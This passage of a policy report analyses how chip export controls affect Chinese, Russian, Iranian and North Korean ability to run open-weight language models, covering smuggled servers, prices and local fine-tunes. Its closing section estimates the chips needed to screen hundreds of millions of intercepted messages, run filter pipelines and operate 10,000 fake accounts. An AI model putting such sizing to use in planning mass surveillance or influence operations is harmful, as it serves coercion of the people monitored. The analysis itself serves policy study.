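Nvidia cites this difference to argue that the PLA's purchases hardly matter. Its spokesman John Rizzo told The New York Times that advanced AI systems typically run on 100,000 chips or more, and that China has enough domestic chips for all its military uses, "with millions to spare". The first point applies to training frontier models and serving them to the public, but a unit can host a downloaded model on 16 chips. The second is exaggerated, since Huawei has made fewer than three million Ascend chips since the start of 2024 and its customers still want more. But if the PLA needs only a few thousand, Rizzo is right that China has enough for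 its military, because the state could supply them without noticeably worsening the shortage for anyone else.

It is well established that the security agencies are small buyers, but there is less evidence that they are favoured ones. China has rules that encourage its military to buy Chinese technology, and 100 Trust is cleared for secret projects, which gives the PLA a dependable route to Ascends. The PLA seems to get no priority for Nvidia chips. The Jiangnan Institute of Computing Technology, which does research for the PLA's cyber force, had to reissue several requests in another form after the controls of 2022 and 2023 because the original tenders had failed. Costello told The New York Times that the military took about a year to adapt, lowered some of its technical requirements and began buying through new intermediaries, including shell companies. The military would not have needed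 these intermediaries if it had first claim on the country's stock.

So the controls did affect the police and military, causing delays, higher prices and extra work, mostly when they insisted on American chips. The shortage has affected companies more because they need so many chips at once. When DeepSeek was short of chips for V4 in spring 2026, customers of its online service had to wait, while a ministry with its own servers could download the weights and start running the model.

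A chip shortage at the companies can still affect the army later. McFaul and Bresnick argue that the PLA relies on models from commercial laboratories such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, which trained many of them on American chips, so slowing the laboratories also slows the military. This is a stronger case for the controls than trying to keep 16 chips from a military unit, but it is weakened by the fact that the best open models are still only months behind the closed ones.

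## Russia: imported servers and models built on foreign open weights

Russia has no equivalent of Huawei's Ascend chips. Every accelerator that a Russian agency could use to host a large model is imported. Some were bought before the 2022 invasion of Ukraine, and those bought since came mostly from sellers who evaded the embargo.

### How many chips Russia has

In March 2025 Russian data centres had about 10,000 graphics processors, according to www1.ru's *AI Market in Russia Lacks Video Cards* (2025). Russia's stock may have been about as large as the H200 deliveries that ByteDance and Tencent each received in 2026. Even so, 10,000 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each could hold about 310 copies of Kimi K3. Executives at the telecoms companies Rostelecom and MTS thought Russia would need 70,000 processors by 2030, but both companies sell cloud computing, so they have an interest in stressing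 the shortage.

The oldest large clusters belong to Yandex, Russia's main search company, and Sber, the state-controlled bank that develops the GigaChat models. Yandex had three machines on the November 2021 list of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, with about 3,800 A100s in total. Sber had two, with about 800 A100s and 1,200 older V100s. Yandex's largest machine, Chervonenkis, has nearly 1,600 A100s with 80 gigabytes of memory each, enough for about 50 copies of K3. Some of this capacity may be gone, because Ukrainian drones targeted Russian data centres and supercomputers in 2026, according to *Kazakhstan boosts AI co-operation with Russia* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne.

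Russian factories cannot make substitutes for these chips. Jamestown's *Kremlin Adapting Western Chips for Military AI* reports that Russia hopes to master 28-nanometre production by 2030, which the rest of the industry had in 2011. In January 2026 Sber bought 41.9% of Element, Russia's largest electronics producer, but Element makes parts for defence and industry, not accelerators. CNews' *Иностранные графические процессоры допустят к работе на критической инфраструктуре* (2026) reports that in October a government working group proposed letting state systems and critical infrastructure use foreign graphics processors because there are no domestic ones.

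### The Dell servers and what followed

The largest documented import under the embargo went through an Indian pharmaceutical company, Shreya Life Sciences. It shipped 1,111 Dell PowerEdge XE9680 servers to Russia between April and August 2024, according to trade data that Lin, Srivastava and colleagues analysed for Bloomberg in *How a Mumbai drugmaker is helping Putin get Nvidia AI chips* (2024). Euromaidan Press reports in *Indian pharma company channels sanctioned AI servers used by military to Russia* (2024) that Shreya started in Moscow in 1995 as a medicine distributor and moved into technology in September 2022.

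Bloomberg found specifications for 998 of the servers, all of which had H100s. The other 113 could have had either H100s or AMD's MI300X, since Dell sold the model with either chip, according to Tom's Hardware's *Indian firms secretly funneled AMD, Nvidia AI GPUs to Russia*. An XE9680 holds eight accelerators, so the 998 servers contained about 8,000 H100s. The total value reported in The Decoder's *Indian company ships $300 million worth of AI servers to Russia* works out at $270,000 per server, roughly what a server with eight H100s cost at the time. That price is consistent with the H100 count and suggests that the buyers paid little extra to get round the embargo.

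The 998 servers could run about 250 copies of K3, at 32 H100s per copy, or about 500 copies of DeepSeek V4-Pro, which needs only two servers per copy. Shreya delivered the servers to two Russian trading companies, so it is unclear from the records who ended up using them.

The shipments also cast doubt on the estimate of 10,000. Together with the pre-war machines of Yandex and Sber, they contained nearly 14,000 chips, and Shreya was only one supplier. The estimate may cover only commercial data centres, or the servers may have gone to owners who do not advertise them.

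The US Treasury sanctioned Shreya within days of the Bloomberg article, and other suppliers have not made up for the loss. In November 2026, CNews' *Российский бизнес ищет новые каналы поставок GPU-серверов* reported figures from the Russian AI company Kodik for "parallel imports", goods that dealers bring in without the manufacturer's consent. The number of servers with graphics processors imported this way fell from thousands in 2024 to tens in 2026, and delivery times rose from two months to six. The 2024 figure is consistent with Bloomberg's, but the 2026 figure is harder to check because dealers with good smuggling routes have little reason to disclose them.

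Tens of servers are still enough for several ministries, since fifty servers with eight H200s each could run 25 copies of K3. But to reach 70,000 chips by 2030, Russia would have needed about 12,000 chips, or 1,500 eight-chip servers, each year from 2025.

Companies in Russia still offer new chips. The cloud company Selectel lists H200s and H100s for rent. In December 2025, according to Jamestown, the manufacturer Delta Computers presented a machine that takes up to 20 H200s. With all 20, it would have 2,820 gigabytes of memory, enough for K3 and the caches of a great many users, though a datasheet does not prove that Delta has the chips to fill it.

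### What a copy costs in Moscow

MWS Cloud, part of MTS, calculated the smallest set of Nvidia chips that each of several models would need to handle one request of the maximum length. ComNews' *Купить втридорога* (2026) published the prices of these sets in August, with servers and switches included. The dollar amounts use that day's rate of about 85 roubles to the dollar.

| Model | Smallest set | Price in Russia |
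|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 8 B300s | 80 million roubles ($940,000) |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 8 H200s | 55 million roubles ($650,000) |
| GLM-5.2, a Chinese model with 744 billion parameters | 8 H200s | 55 million roubles ($650,000) |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 1 B300 | 10 million roubles ($120,000) |
| Cotype Pro 3, a Russian model with 27 billion parameters | 1 A100 | 3 million roubles ($35,000) |

The average price of a set rose 2.8-fold in a year, from 13.7 million roubles to 38.8 million, mostly because the newer models are larger. Prices for identical hardware rose less. Eight H200s went from 35 million roubles to 55 million, and a pair of H100s stayed at 7.5 million.

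Sergei Minevich, purchasing director of the server supplier Berger, told ComNews that an H200 could realistically cost $75,000 to $90,000 in the second half of 2026. That is two and a half to three times the usual price, and well above the $61,500 that the blacklisted Chinese university paid. One copy of K3 needs 16 H200s, which would together cost $700,000 to $1 million more than at the usual price.

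### Which models Russian companies run

Yandex's own models accounted for only 54% of the tokens its AI Studio platform processed in the first half of 2026, according to Meduza's *Demand for Chinese AI models surged in Russia* (2026), which draws on the newspaper Kommersant. Alibaba's Qwen accounted for 21.2%, DeepSeek for 13.5% and OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS for 7.5%. On MWS Cloud, the leading Chinese models were Qwen, GLM and Kimi. The Moscow Times' *Russian Businesses Turn to Chinese AI Models as Demand Surges* (2026) reports that Russian customers choose Chinese models partly because they are cheap and can run on domestic infrastructure. Chinese services are also easier to pay for under sanctions.

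Some of this traffic may leave the country, because Russian platforms also resell access to models that run elsewhere. But MWS was running GLM-5.2 in its own cloud by July, according to CNews' *MWS Cloud развернула GLM 5.2 в собственном облаке* (2026).

**T-Bank**, a large online bank, retrains Qwen models to improve their Russian. Its first T-pro model, released in December 2024, is a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters that T-Bank trained on about 140 billion more tokens. That much training would take 64 H100s about 15 days at a third of their top speed. T-pro 2.0 followed in 2025, based on the next generation of Qwen.

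For the second version, T-Bank also changed the model's vocabulary so that Russian text breaks into fewer tokens. This matters to a country short of chips because the same hardware can then produce more text. By the rule of thumb in Meduza's glossary, 100 tokens make about 75 English words but only 35 to 40 Russian ones, so at the same token rate a server produces Russian words about half as fast as English ones.

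Yandex also started from Qwen weights when it trained YandexGPT 5 Pro, released in February 2025. Yandex's 54% share on its own platform therefore overstates how far its customers have avoided Chinese technology.

**Sber** borrowed the design of DeepSeek V3 but says it trained its own weights from scratch. The preview of GigaChat Ultra, whose weights Sber published in November 2025, has 702 billion parameters, 36 billion of them active. It closely follows V3, which has 671 billion parameters with 37 billion active, and uses the same method to compress its cache. Because the designs are so similar, serving software written for V3 can run GigaChat with few changes.

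If Sber used as many tokens as DeepSeek did for V3, 14.8 trillion, the training would have taken about 2.7 million H100-hours, or nearly four months on 1,000 H100s. Sber's two pre-war machines would have needed about six months if all their chips were A100s. Most are slower V100s, so the training would have taken even longer, and Sber may have used newer chips as well. It has a mix of Western and Chinese chips, according to www1.ru's *Sber wants to buy Chinese processors for "GigaChat"* (2026).

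### State and military users

Russia lets its defence ministry and sanctioned buyers keep their purchases out of the public procurement system, so there is no public record comparable to the thousands of Chinese military tenders. The clearest links to the state are the companies that host the models. Sber and Rostelecom are both state-controlled, and Rostelecom's data-centre group includes the cloud company Turbo Oblako. In August 2026 Turbo Oblako was offering a model with 753 billion parameters, according to CNews' *Миллион токенов контекста и 753 млрд параметров* (2026). The size suggests a version of GLM-5.2. A ministry that used such a cloud would not be hosting the model itself, but its data would stay within a state-controlled company, which may be sufficient for ordinary paperwork.

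For the armed forces, Jamestown reports that the Kremlin relies on smuggled hardware to narrow a lag of three to five years behind the United States and China. This evidence concerns chips and does not establish that a military unit runs Qwen, DeepSeek or Kimi, although nothing in the hardware would prevent it.

Russian law could also restrict the use of foreign models. The oil company Rosneft has objected to a requirement that only Russian companies develop and train neural networks, using Russian data, and called it technically impossible to meet, according to Charter97's *Санкции оставили Россию без передовых чипов для развития ИИ* (2026). A strict version would rule out Qwen and any model built on it. IntelliNews' *Russia is not even a contender in the global AI race* describes Russia's first AI law, adopted in July 2026, as an inadvertent admission that the country has almost no "sovereign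 AI" to regulate.

### Chinese chips

Sber's chief executive, German Gref, went to China in May 2026 to discuss access to the most advanced Chinese chips. A person with knowledge of the talks told Reuters they were inconclusive. Tom's Hardware's *Russia's Sberbank wants Chinese chips for its GigaChat AI* notes that Sber would need large numbers of both versions of the Ascend 950, which Huawei's Chinese customers also want. In its count of who owns the world's AI chips, Epoch AI (2026) assigns all Ascends to Chinese customers because it has no evidence of significant sales abroad.

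Older Ascend chips would still be useful to a host. *Стоимость развертывания LLM за год выросла почти втрое* (Открытые системы, 2026) reports that the 910B might cost half to two-thirds as much as a comparable Nvidia chip. MWS Cloud confirmed that five of the seven 2026 models it studied can run on the 910B. Those five models need an average of 13.6 chips each. The 910B has only 64 gigabytes of memory, so K3's weights alone would fill 25 of them.

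Russian companies would also have to do a lot of engineering. Artem Karanovich, AI director of the IT company Reksoft, says in the Vedomosti interview *В поисках новых мощностей* (2026) that the chips come without English documentation or the usual support, only partly run software written for Nvidia, and do not work with Russian operating systems such as Astra Linux, which critical infrastructure uses. Reksoft is setting up a laboratory to solve such problems for customers, so Karanovich has a reason to emphasise them. But the rest of the market seems equally cautious. Vedomosti's *ПАКи с китайскими GPU могут выйти на российский рынок в 2027 году* (2026) reports that ready-made systems with Chinese accelerators may go on sale in Russia in 2027, but that suppliers do not yet expect them to replace Nvidia on a large scale. CNews' *Россия ищет замену Nvidia* (2026), a comparison of Chinese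 accelerators, refers to a "microchip hunger" among Russian companies.

### Renting in Kazakhstan

After the drone attacks, President Putin signed a decree that lets Russian companies use data centres abroad if the security services agree. Kazakhstan is the most obvious place. On 26 November 2026 its president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, told Putin in Moscow that Sber and Yandex were welcome there. A month earlier the Kazakh group Freedom Holding had announced an order for up to 300 servers, each with eight Nvidia B300 chips. They could run up to 300 copies of K3, about as many as Russia's estimated 2025 stock of chips could run.

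There is no evidence that Russian customers will get any of them. Freedom's founder, Timur Turlov, gave up Russian citizenship in 2022 and cut business ties with the country. The American rule of November 2026 also covers customers headquartered in Russia. At roughly 60,000 TPP per chip, a data centre could supply such customers with about 200 B300s before its supplier needed a licence. That would be enough to run 25 copies of K3. But Sber has been under full American blocking sanctions since April 2022, so a Kazakh company that served it would risk sanctions itself.

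Washington has some influence over the outcome. Kazakhstan is the only country in both the American and the Chinese AI initiatives, and American officials have signalled that it may have to choose between them, according to RFE/RL's *In US-China AI Race, Kazakhstan Faces Pressure To Pick A Side*. Russian companies could instead rent Ascend chips from Huawei's new overseas service, though neither option suits secret files.

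### What the embargo decides for Russia

Chip export controls do not stop a Russian ministry from running one copy of a large open-weight model. The hardware costs under $1 million, delivery takes about six months, and Russian clouds already run models of this class.

Nor does it prevent retraining. T-Bank and Yandex have both done it, and Russia's prewar chips would be enough to retrain much larger models than theirs. If Chervonenkis is intact, it could fully fine-tune V4-Pro on 100 billion tokens of Russian text in about two days, or K3 in four or five. Building new frontier models is harder. Gref told a Sber conference in 2026 that Russian models were about six months behind Chinese ones and that the gap would probably persist, according to Говорит Москва's *Герман Греф заявил об отставании российских нейросетей от китайских моделей ИИ* (2026). He explained that the winners are now those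 who can run many experiments in parallel, which takes a lot of computing power.

Maxim Oreshkin, deputy head of Putin's administration, played this down at the same event, arguing that how people use a model matters more than its size. He has a point for governments that only want to apply AI, since they can replace a Russian model that is six months behind with a Chinese one as soon as the weights appear. IntelliNews' *Russian AI accelerates but sanctions leave it trailing global leaders* quotes an industry expert who says a growing number of Russian companies are adapting open models. But keeping up is getting more expensive. The cheapest hardware for Moonshot's best open model cost 35 million roubles in 2025 and 80 million in 2026, and a server bought for Kimi K2 cannot hold K3.

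The embargo mainly limits how many copies of a model Russia can run. Use of graphics processors in Russian clouds grew sixfold in the year to the first half of 2026, by IntelliNews' figures, while imports of new servers collapsed. Sber calls the shortage of computing power a major constraint on the Russian AI market, and Putin told the November conference that electricity, power grids and complex components were becoming bottlenecks. If the state used a tenth of the estimated 10,000 chips, it could run about 30 copies of K3. To run many more, it would have to take chips from Sber, Yandex and their customers.

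## Iran and North Korea: small stocks of chips under a full embargo

Iran and North Korea reveal far less about their AI hardware than China or Russia does. Most of the evidence comes from official announcements, a few research papers and traces that North Korean hackers left on a server. It is too limited to count either state's chips, but it gives some idea of what stocks are plausible, and one can calculate which models those stocks could run.

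### Iran's national AI platform

On 15 March 2025 Iran presented a prototype of a national AI platform developed with Sharif University of Technology in Tehran. The platform is supposed to keep working when the internet is down (Iran International's *Iran unveils national AI platform prototype*, 2025), so its models have to run inside the country. Hossein Afshin, the vice-president for science and technology, said at the launch that Iran would no longer depend on foreign APIs, which let software use models on another company's servers (CISTC's *Iran launches national AI platform, smart pathway*). The platform should also support decisions across government (TV BRICS's *Iran unveils national AI platform to boost tech infrastructure and data security*, 2025).

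Official accounts of the hardware are hard to reconcile. In *Iran embarks on AI development with national open-source platform*, CISTC, a state body for scientific cooperation, credits the prototype to a "robust" farm of graphics processors. Five months later, Afshin was still promising to switch the farm on. Iran Daily's *Iran to launch national GPU farm for AI training by late September* and the news agency ANA (2025) both quote him as saying that the equipment was ready, but Iran Daily gives the start date as late September and ANA as early October. Both dates are probably translations of the start of the Iranian month Mehr, 23 September. If the farm existed in March, it was at most partly running.

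These statements omit the number and type of chips. When Afshin announced plans for a GPU data centre, the trade publication Data Center Dynamics noted that it was unclear which processors Iran could use under sanctions.

Iran unveiled an older machine, the Simorgh supercomputer at Amirkabir University of Technology, in May 2021 at a cost of about $4.5 million. It performs a quadrillion operations a second, and state media acknowledged that some of its hardware came from abroad, according to HPCwire (2021). Data Center Dynamics described the machine as built with black-market technology.

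Simorgh's speed is a poor guide to which models it could hold. Supercomputer speeds usually refer to 64-bit arithmetic, and about 130 of Nvidia's V100s would reach Simorgh's speed at that precision. At 32 gigabytes each, they would have 4.1 terabytes of memory, enough in theory for two copies of Kimi K3. If the officials meant 16-bit arithmetic, eight V100s would be enough to reach that speed, and their 256 gigabytes could hold DeepSeek V4-Flash but neither of the larger models. Iran did not disclose the specifications, and the machine may have no accelerators.

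### The models inside

Iranian officials also give different accounts of where the platform's technology comes from. CISTC's *Iran unveils national open-source AI platform to align with global advancements* attributes the platform entirely to indigenous technologies. But in CISTC's *Iran to launch open-source AI platform with government support*, Afshin described a strategy of using and localising successful global models, without naming any. Both accounts could be true if Iranian engineers wrote the software around the models but downloaded the weights.

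Iranian developers have adapted foreign weights. Researchers at the University of Tehran made PersianMind, released in 2024, from Meta's Llama 2, and the Iranian company Part made Dorna from Llama 3 8B. PersianMind has about 7 billion parameters and was further trained on roughly 2 billion tokens of Persian text. One H100 at a third of its top speed could do that training in two or three days, so Iran can retrain small models with very little hardware. It is unknown whether any Iranian ministry runs a model the size of K3 or V4-Pro.

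### Blackouts and the war

Afshin warned in August 2025 that "the country's circumstances" might slightly delay the GPU farm. He could have meant the war with Israel that June or the electricity shortage, which had led the authorities to close offices on hot days.

Electricity is a bigger problem for a farm than for a single copy of a model. Two servers with eight H200s apiece together draw about 20 kilowatts at full load, plus cooling, which an ordinary diesel generator can supply. A thousand H200s need about 1.5 megawatts. Iran can generate that much too, but such a site needs a dependable grid connection or a small power station, and it competes with factories and homes for electricity during blackouts.

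The final release of the national platform was due in March 2026, weeks after the United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February. It is unclear whether Iran met that date, and there is little public evidence of what the war did to Iranian data centres. Fighting has since stopped, but *Iran threatens to attack AI data centers* (Warwick, 2026) reports that Iran's security chief has threatened to strike AI data centres if the war with the United States resumes. Iran's own farm would presumably be at risk too. Two servers in a basement are much harder to find and bomb than a large data centre, so the war probably threatens Iran's ability to run many copies of a model more than its ability to run one.

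### North Korea's old graphics cards

North Korea showed its first known AI chatbot, Fountain of Wisdom, at an exhibition in Pyongyang in October 2026. It answers questions on science and technology in Korean or English and translates between them. Kim Il Sung University and a Pyongyang software company built it, according to Dunya News' *North Korea shows off AI chatbot at IT exhibition* (2026), a Reuters report on an analysis by 38 North, an American website that studies the country. The developers did not disclose the hardware. 38 North thinks the model is more likely to be an open-weight one, such as Google's Gemma or Alibaba's Qwen, than one created in North Korea.

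The Institute for National Security Strategy (INSS) in Seoul reached the same conclusion from North Korean research papers, as 박 (2026) reports in *INSS "북한 AI '지혜의 샘', 해외모델 개조했을 것"*. A 2022 paper from Kim Il Sung University lists four Nvidia Titan XPs, gaming cards from 2017, and a 2025 paper from the State Academy of Sciences lists one Tesla P100, a data-centre chip from 2016. The only language model INSS believes North Koreans have trained from scratch is a small one that assists handwriting recognition.

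INSS estimates that training a chatbot from scratch on four such cards would take decades, which seems about right. A Titan XP performs about 12 trillion operations a second, so at a third of their top speed, four of them would need about 47 years to train a model with 2 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens. The same cards could adapt a finished model much faster, training an adapter for an 8-billion-parameter model on 10,000 long examples in a little over a day.

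The chatbot's controls are weaker evidence that its model is foreign. An on-screen warning forbids socio-political and "uncultured" questions, and a classifier passes on only questions it labels as factual. INSS suspects that the developers want to block knowledge that the model learned from foreign text, including South Korean web pages, and that further training on North Korean material would not erase. It concedes that a home-grown model could have the same controls.

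The papers also show that some hardware gets through the embargo. North Korean researchers have listed an RTX 2070, a gaming card that Nvidia released ten months after the UN ban of December 2017. North Korea may have better hardware that the papers do not mention, particularly in military institutes that publish nothing. The Institute for the Study of War (2026), an American research group, reported in July that North Korea might be acquiring advanced graphics cards illicitly. Outside monitoring has also weakened. A Russian veto ended the UN's panel of experts on North Korean sanctions in 2024, and the group of 11 countries that replaced it has no UN mandate.

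INSS concludes that North Korea can build a chatbot without advanced chips and that sanctions centred on blocking chips need rethinking. The first claim is well supported, but only for small models. Four Titan XPs have 48 gigabytes of memory, enough to hold a 32-billion-parameter model at 4 bits and generate at most about 34 tokens a second for one user. V4-Flash would need more than three times that memory. In February 2025 NK News' *How North Korea could leverage China's DeepSeek AI model* suggested DeepSeek R1 as a base for a North Korean model, but the full R1 would need 14 times as much memory as those cards have.

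### Computing that North Koreans use abroad

North Korean operatives can use AI without any AI chips in North Korea. In September 2025 the South Korean security company Genians reported that a suspected North Korean group had used ChatGPT to draft a fake South Korean military identity card for a phishing attack (Fortune, 2025). North Koreans who work remotely for foreign companies under false identities also use AI to fabricate work and disguise their faces. American companies own the chips that run these services, so the export controls do not affect this use, but the companies can close the accounts, as OpenAI did with North Korean users in early 2025. Soon afterwards a propaganda video showed researchers at Kim Il Sung University learning about ChatGPT with a program called "GPT-4 Real Case: Writing" (Jung, 2025, *North Korea shows signs of ramping up ChatGPT use*).

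Some hackers have begun to host models themselves. In August 2026 Genians described logs from a server belonging to Kimsuky, a group under North Korea's military intelligence agency. The group had installed Ollama, GPT4All and Msty, which are programs for running open models locally. Ollama had created the key files it makes on first launch, so somebody had run it. A GPT4All database showed that the group had tried to connect its own documents to a model so that the model could answer questions about them. Some of those documents may have been stolen. The server also held Whisper, OpenAI's open model for transcribing speech.

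Genians found neither training data nor the files that fine-tuning produces. The hacking group had saved Korean-language tutorials on basic tasks, which suggests it was still learning. The logs do not show what graphics card the server had, if any, or where it was. Some of the group's malware connected to an address in South Korea, so the server may well have been outside North Korea.

Renting chips abroad could provide much more computing power. Kim (2024), in *North Korea's Artificial Intelligence Research*, a study for 38 North, says sanctions may have held back hardware purchases while research continued. Kim also suggested that North Koreans could use cloud services such as Google Colab and Microsoft Azure, according to TechSpot. They would have to hide their identities, as North Korea's remote workers already do in their jobs.

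### What a small stock could run

Either state could plausibly have a hundred gaming cards or two smuggled servers, though no public proof exists that either has them in one place. The table shows how many copies of each model would fit if the whole stock ran only that model and 15% of the memory were set aside for working space.

| Stock | Total memory | Kimi K3 | DeepSeek V4-Pro | DeepSeek V4-Flash |
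|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 Titan XPs | 48 GB | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 RTX 2070s | 800 GB | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 100 RTX 5090s | 3,200 GB | 1 | 2 | 12 |
| 2 servers with 8 H100s each | 1,280 GB | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| 2 servers with 8 H200s each | 2,256 GB | 1 | 2 | 8 |

Two H200 servers are by far the most convenient of these. Running K3, they could serve eight people at once at about 43 tokens a second each, as in vessl's test. Running two copies of V4-Pro at the throughput SemiAnalysis measured on H200s, they would generate about 2,500 tokens a second, enough for about 95 simultaneous users at 26 tokens a second each. If each official has a request running 5% of the time, they could serve an agency of about 1,900 people.

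A hundred RTX 5090s have more memory than the two H200 servers, but that memory is split into 32 gigabytes per card. Each of K3's 93 layers takes up about 17 gigabytes, so a card can hold only one. The simplest arrangement would use 93 cards in a chain, each passing its result to the next. Reading 137 gigabytes for each token, one card at a time, limits a single user to 13 tokens a second, and delays between the dozen or so machines holding the cards would reduce that further. Dozens of people could share the chain because each card can work on a different request, but the whole copy of the model stops if one card fails.

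V4-Flash suits gaming cards better, since a copy fits in one machine with eight RTX 5090s. The maximum speed for one user would be about 140 to 280 tokens a second. If the cards fell as far short of their limit as Nvidia's GB300s did with K3, the user would get 17 to 35 tokens a second. Twelve such machines could each serve a different office.

Alternatively, each card could run its own model with about 32 billion parameters. At 4 bits per parameter, the weights take up 16 gigabytes, leaving room for about eight short conversations at once per card, or 800 across all hundred cards. An agency that mainly wants translation and summaries might prefer this setup because it needs no fast links between cards and a broken card affects only a few users.

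The older RTX 2070s would be less useful in practice than they look in the table. Each copy of V4-Flash would need 24 of them and, as on Huawei's 910C, specially written routines for DeepSeek's number formats. Compression could help a state with so little memory. In July 2026 the South Korean company Nota compressed Solar Open 2, a South Korean model, to run on two H100s instead of eight, according to *노타, 업스테이지 '솔라 오픈2' GPU 8장→2장으로 줄였다* (이, 2026). Two H100s have as much memory as five RTX 5090s.

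### Chips, electricity or staff

In North Korea, the first limit on self-hosting appears to be chips. The graphics cards described in the country's published papers cannot hold any of the three large models, and 38 North expects the lack of large data centres to hamper the use of the most advanced models. Electricity is scarce, but the state could surely supply 20 kilowatts to a favoured institute.

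Money is unlikely to be the obstacle to a small purchase. The FBI estimates that the remote workers have earned the government between hundreds of millions of dollars and $1 billion in five years, according to Fortune. Two smuggled B200 servers would cost about $1 million at July 2025 prices, less than 1% of those earnings. Pyongyang would still need a seller and a way to get the servers across the Chinese border, but the sixteen chips would be hard to notice among the many thousands that smugglers bring into China each year.

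The evidence on North Korean staff is mixed. *North Korea's International Network for Artificial Intelligence Research* (38 North, 2024) reports that the country's researchers produced 161 AI publications between 2017 and 2023, which ranked it 145th in the world. The ranking probably understates their ability, because isolation keeps scientists from publishing abroad. A defector quoted in *Overseas experts worry how North Korea might use AI* (NK Insider) said the country has gifted mathematics students but has difficulty with international exchange, internet access and powerful hardware. The government is trying to train more specialists. It announced new university AI departments in July 2025, and in October 2026 it agreed with Russia on more exchanges in AI (Sokolin, 2026, *North Korean, Russian education chiefs agree to boost exchanges in AI*).

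**In Iran**, chips are probably also the tightest limit, but this is less certain because the GPU farm could hold anything from a few dozen processors to thousands. If Iran obtained thousands of chips, electricity could become the tighter limit. Iran should have enough staff for hosting, since the platform alone had a team of 100. Officials rank the country among the top 12 to 14 in AI knowledge creation, according to Press TV's *Iran ranks among world's top 14 nations in AI knowledge creation* (2026). Keeping skilled staff is harder. Only half of Iranian graduates have jobs, according to a 2025 study by Texas A&M University and the Hoover Institution, and the lack of opportunities leads many students to consider emigrating.

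## How many chips a state's coercive work would need, and what analysts conclude

A police force or security service that hosts a model also needs enough chips to keep up with its work. The number depends on the task, because reading intercepted messages, compiling files on suspects, running fake accounts and breaking into computers use a model in very different ways.

### Reading 100 million messages a day

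Suppose a security service collects 100 million messages a day and wants DeepSeek V4-Pro to read each one and write a short verdict. At 200 tokens per message, including the verdict, the model would process 20 billion tokens a day, or about 231,000 a second. Two hundred tokens are about 150 English words, far more than most chat messages contain, because the model also needs some of the earlier conversation to understand a message such as "same place as last time".

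In SemiAnalysis' document test, one B200 running V4-Pro handled 2,742 tokens a second, about a ninth of them output. That ratio suits this job because it allows a verdict of about 22 tokens per message. At that rate, processing 231,000 tokens a second would take 85 chips. The eleven servers needed to hold them would have cost about $5.4 million at the Chinese black-market price of July 2025.

The job would take more of the older chips. SemiAnalysis measured 370 tokens a second per H200 when V4-Pro wrote as much as it read, and at that rate the job would take about 630 chips. Screening should need fewer, because it is mostly reading, which takes less time per token than writing. Somala estimates in *Ban the H20*, a guest article for the newsletter ChinaTalk, that chips run at only about 10% of their top speed when they generate text. At that rate, an H100 would process about 1,000 tokens a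 second with V4-Pro, and 230 of them could do the job. Russia had an estimated 10,000 chips in 2025, so it would have to set aside between 2% and 6% of them.

These figures assume that messages arrive evenly through the day or can wait to be processed. If a tenth of the day's messages arrive in the busiest hour and the service wants alerts within minutes, it needs about 200 B200s instead of 85.

A whole country produces far more text. If 100 million people each send 50 messages a day, the service needs about 4,200 B200s, or between 11,500 and 31,000 Hopper chips, to read all 5 billion. China could find that many, since 4,200 B200s have only about 1.5% of the computing power that smugglers had brought into China by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's middle estimate. Russia probably could not, even if it took every chip from Sber and Yandex.

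A security service that already knows whom it wants to watch needs few chips. Two servers with eight H200s each, which Iran or North Korea could plausibly obtain, can process about 2.6 million messages a day with V4-Pro. That is enough to cover every message from about 50,000 people if each sends 50 a day.

### Reasoning, filters and agents

Models often judge difficult text better if they first write out their reasoning. Suppose this raises the total from 200 tokens per message to 2,000. Nearly all the extra tokens are output, which is much slower to process than input. At the 300 tokens a second that a B200 wrote in the document test, the job would take about 7,000 chips, roughly eighty times as many as at 200 tokens per message. Dividing by the same B200 speed as before would give only about 840.

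That number is probably too high for a well-run system. The B200 was generating 75 tokens a second for each user, which is faster than a police computer working through a queue needs. Huawei's 910C generated 1,943 tokens a second with the smaller DeepSeek-R1 when each user got about 20 tokens a second. At that rate, 1,100 910Cs, or about three of Huawei's CloudMatrix systems, could do the work.

The service would need far fewer chips if a small model screened the messages first. An 8-billion-parameter model such as Llama 3.1 8B needs about 16 billion operations per token, a sixth of what V4-Pro needs. At 10% of top speed, 17 B200s or about 90 RTX 5090 gaming cards could run it on all 100 million messages. If the small model flags 1% of the messages, or a million a day, and V4-Pro reasons about those at length, the second stage needs at most 70 more B200s. With B200s for both stages, the service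 would need about 90 chips instead of thousands. However, V4-Pro would not check suspicious messages that the small model failed to flag.

The service may run short of officers before it runs short of chips. If V4-Pro confirms 1% of the million daily messages, officers still have to check 10,000 a day. At two minutes per message, that is full-time work for about 42 people.

*Agents* are models that carry out a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. They use far more computing power than a filter because their requests are much longer. In Quilici and colleagues' test, requests were about 88,000 tokens long, though most of those tokens were cached. If 10,000 agents each sent a request of that length every 30 seconds, the chips would have to process about 29 million tokens a second. At the speeds SemiAnalysis measured in August 2026, that would take about 1,300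 B300s running V4-Pro or 4,800 running Kimi K3.

Running 10,000 fake social media accounts takes much less compute than running 10,000 agents. If each account posts 50 times a day, and the model reads 2,000 tokens and writes 100 for each post, the total is about a billion tokens a day. One B200 server could handle that with spare capacity.

| Task | Tokens a day | Chips |
|---|---|---|
| Summarise 1,000 case files of 100,000 tokens each | 100 million | 8 B200s, mostly idle |
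| Read everything 50,000 people send | 500 million | 16 H200s |
| Run 10,000 fake accounts | 1 billion | 8 B200s |
| Read 100 million messages, with short verdicts | 20 billion | 85 B200s |
| Filter 100 million messages, reason about 1% | 22 billion | 90 B200s |
| Read 5 billion messages, with short verdicts | 1 trillion | 4,200 B200s |
| Reason about each of 100 million messages | 200 billion | 1,100 910Cs to 7,000 B200s |
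| Run 10,000 agents | 2.5 trillion, mostly cached | 1,300 to 4,800 B300s |

The first two rows show the least hardware that can hold the model comfortably, so a smaller workload would not need fewer chips. From 85 chips upwards, the number of chips rises roughly in proportion to the workload.

### The case for tighter controls

Supporters of tighter controls argue that chips matter more now that models do much of their work after training. Venkat Somala, who used to work for the House of Representatives' committee on the Chinese Communist Party, gives three reasons. Reasoning models do better when they can write more tokens before answering. Agents run for hours instead of answering a single question. Models that do AI research can test more ideas if more copies run in parallel, so a small lead in computing power could grow into a large one.

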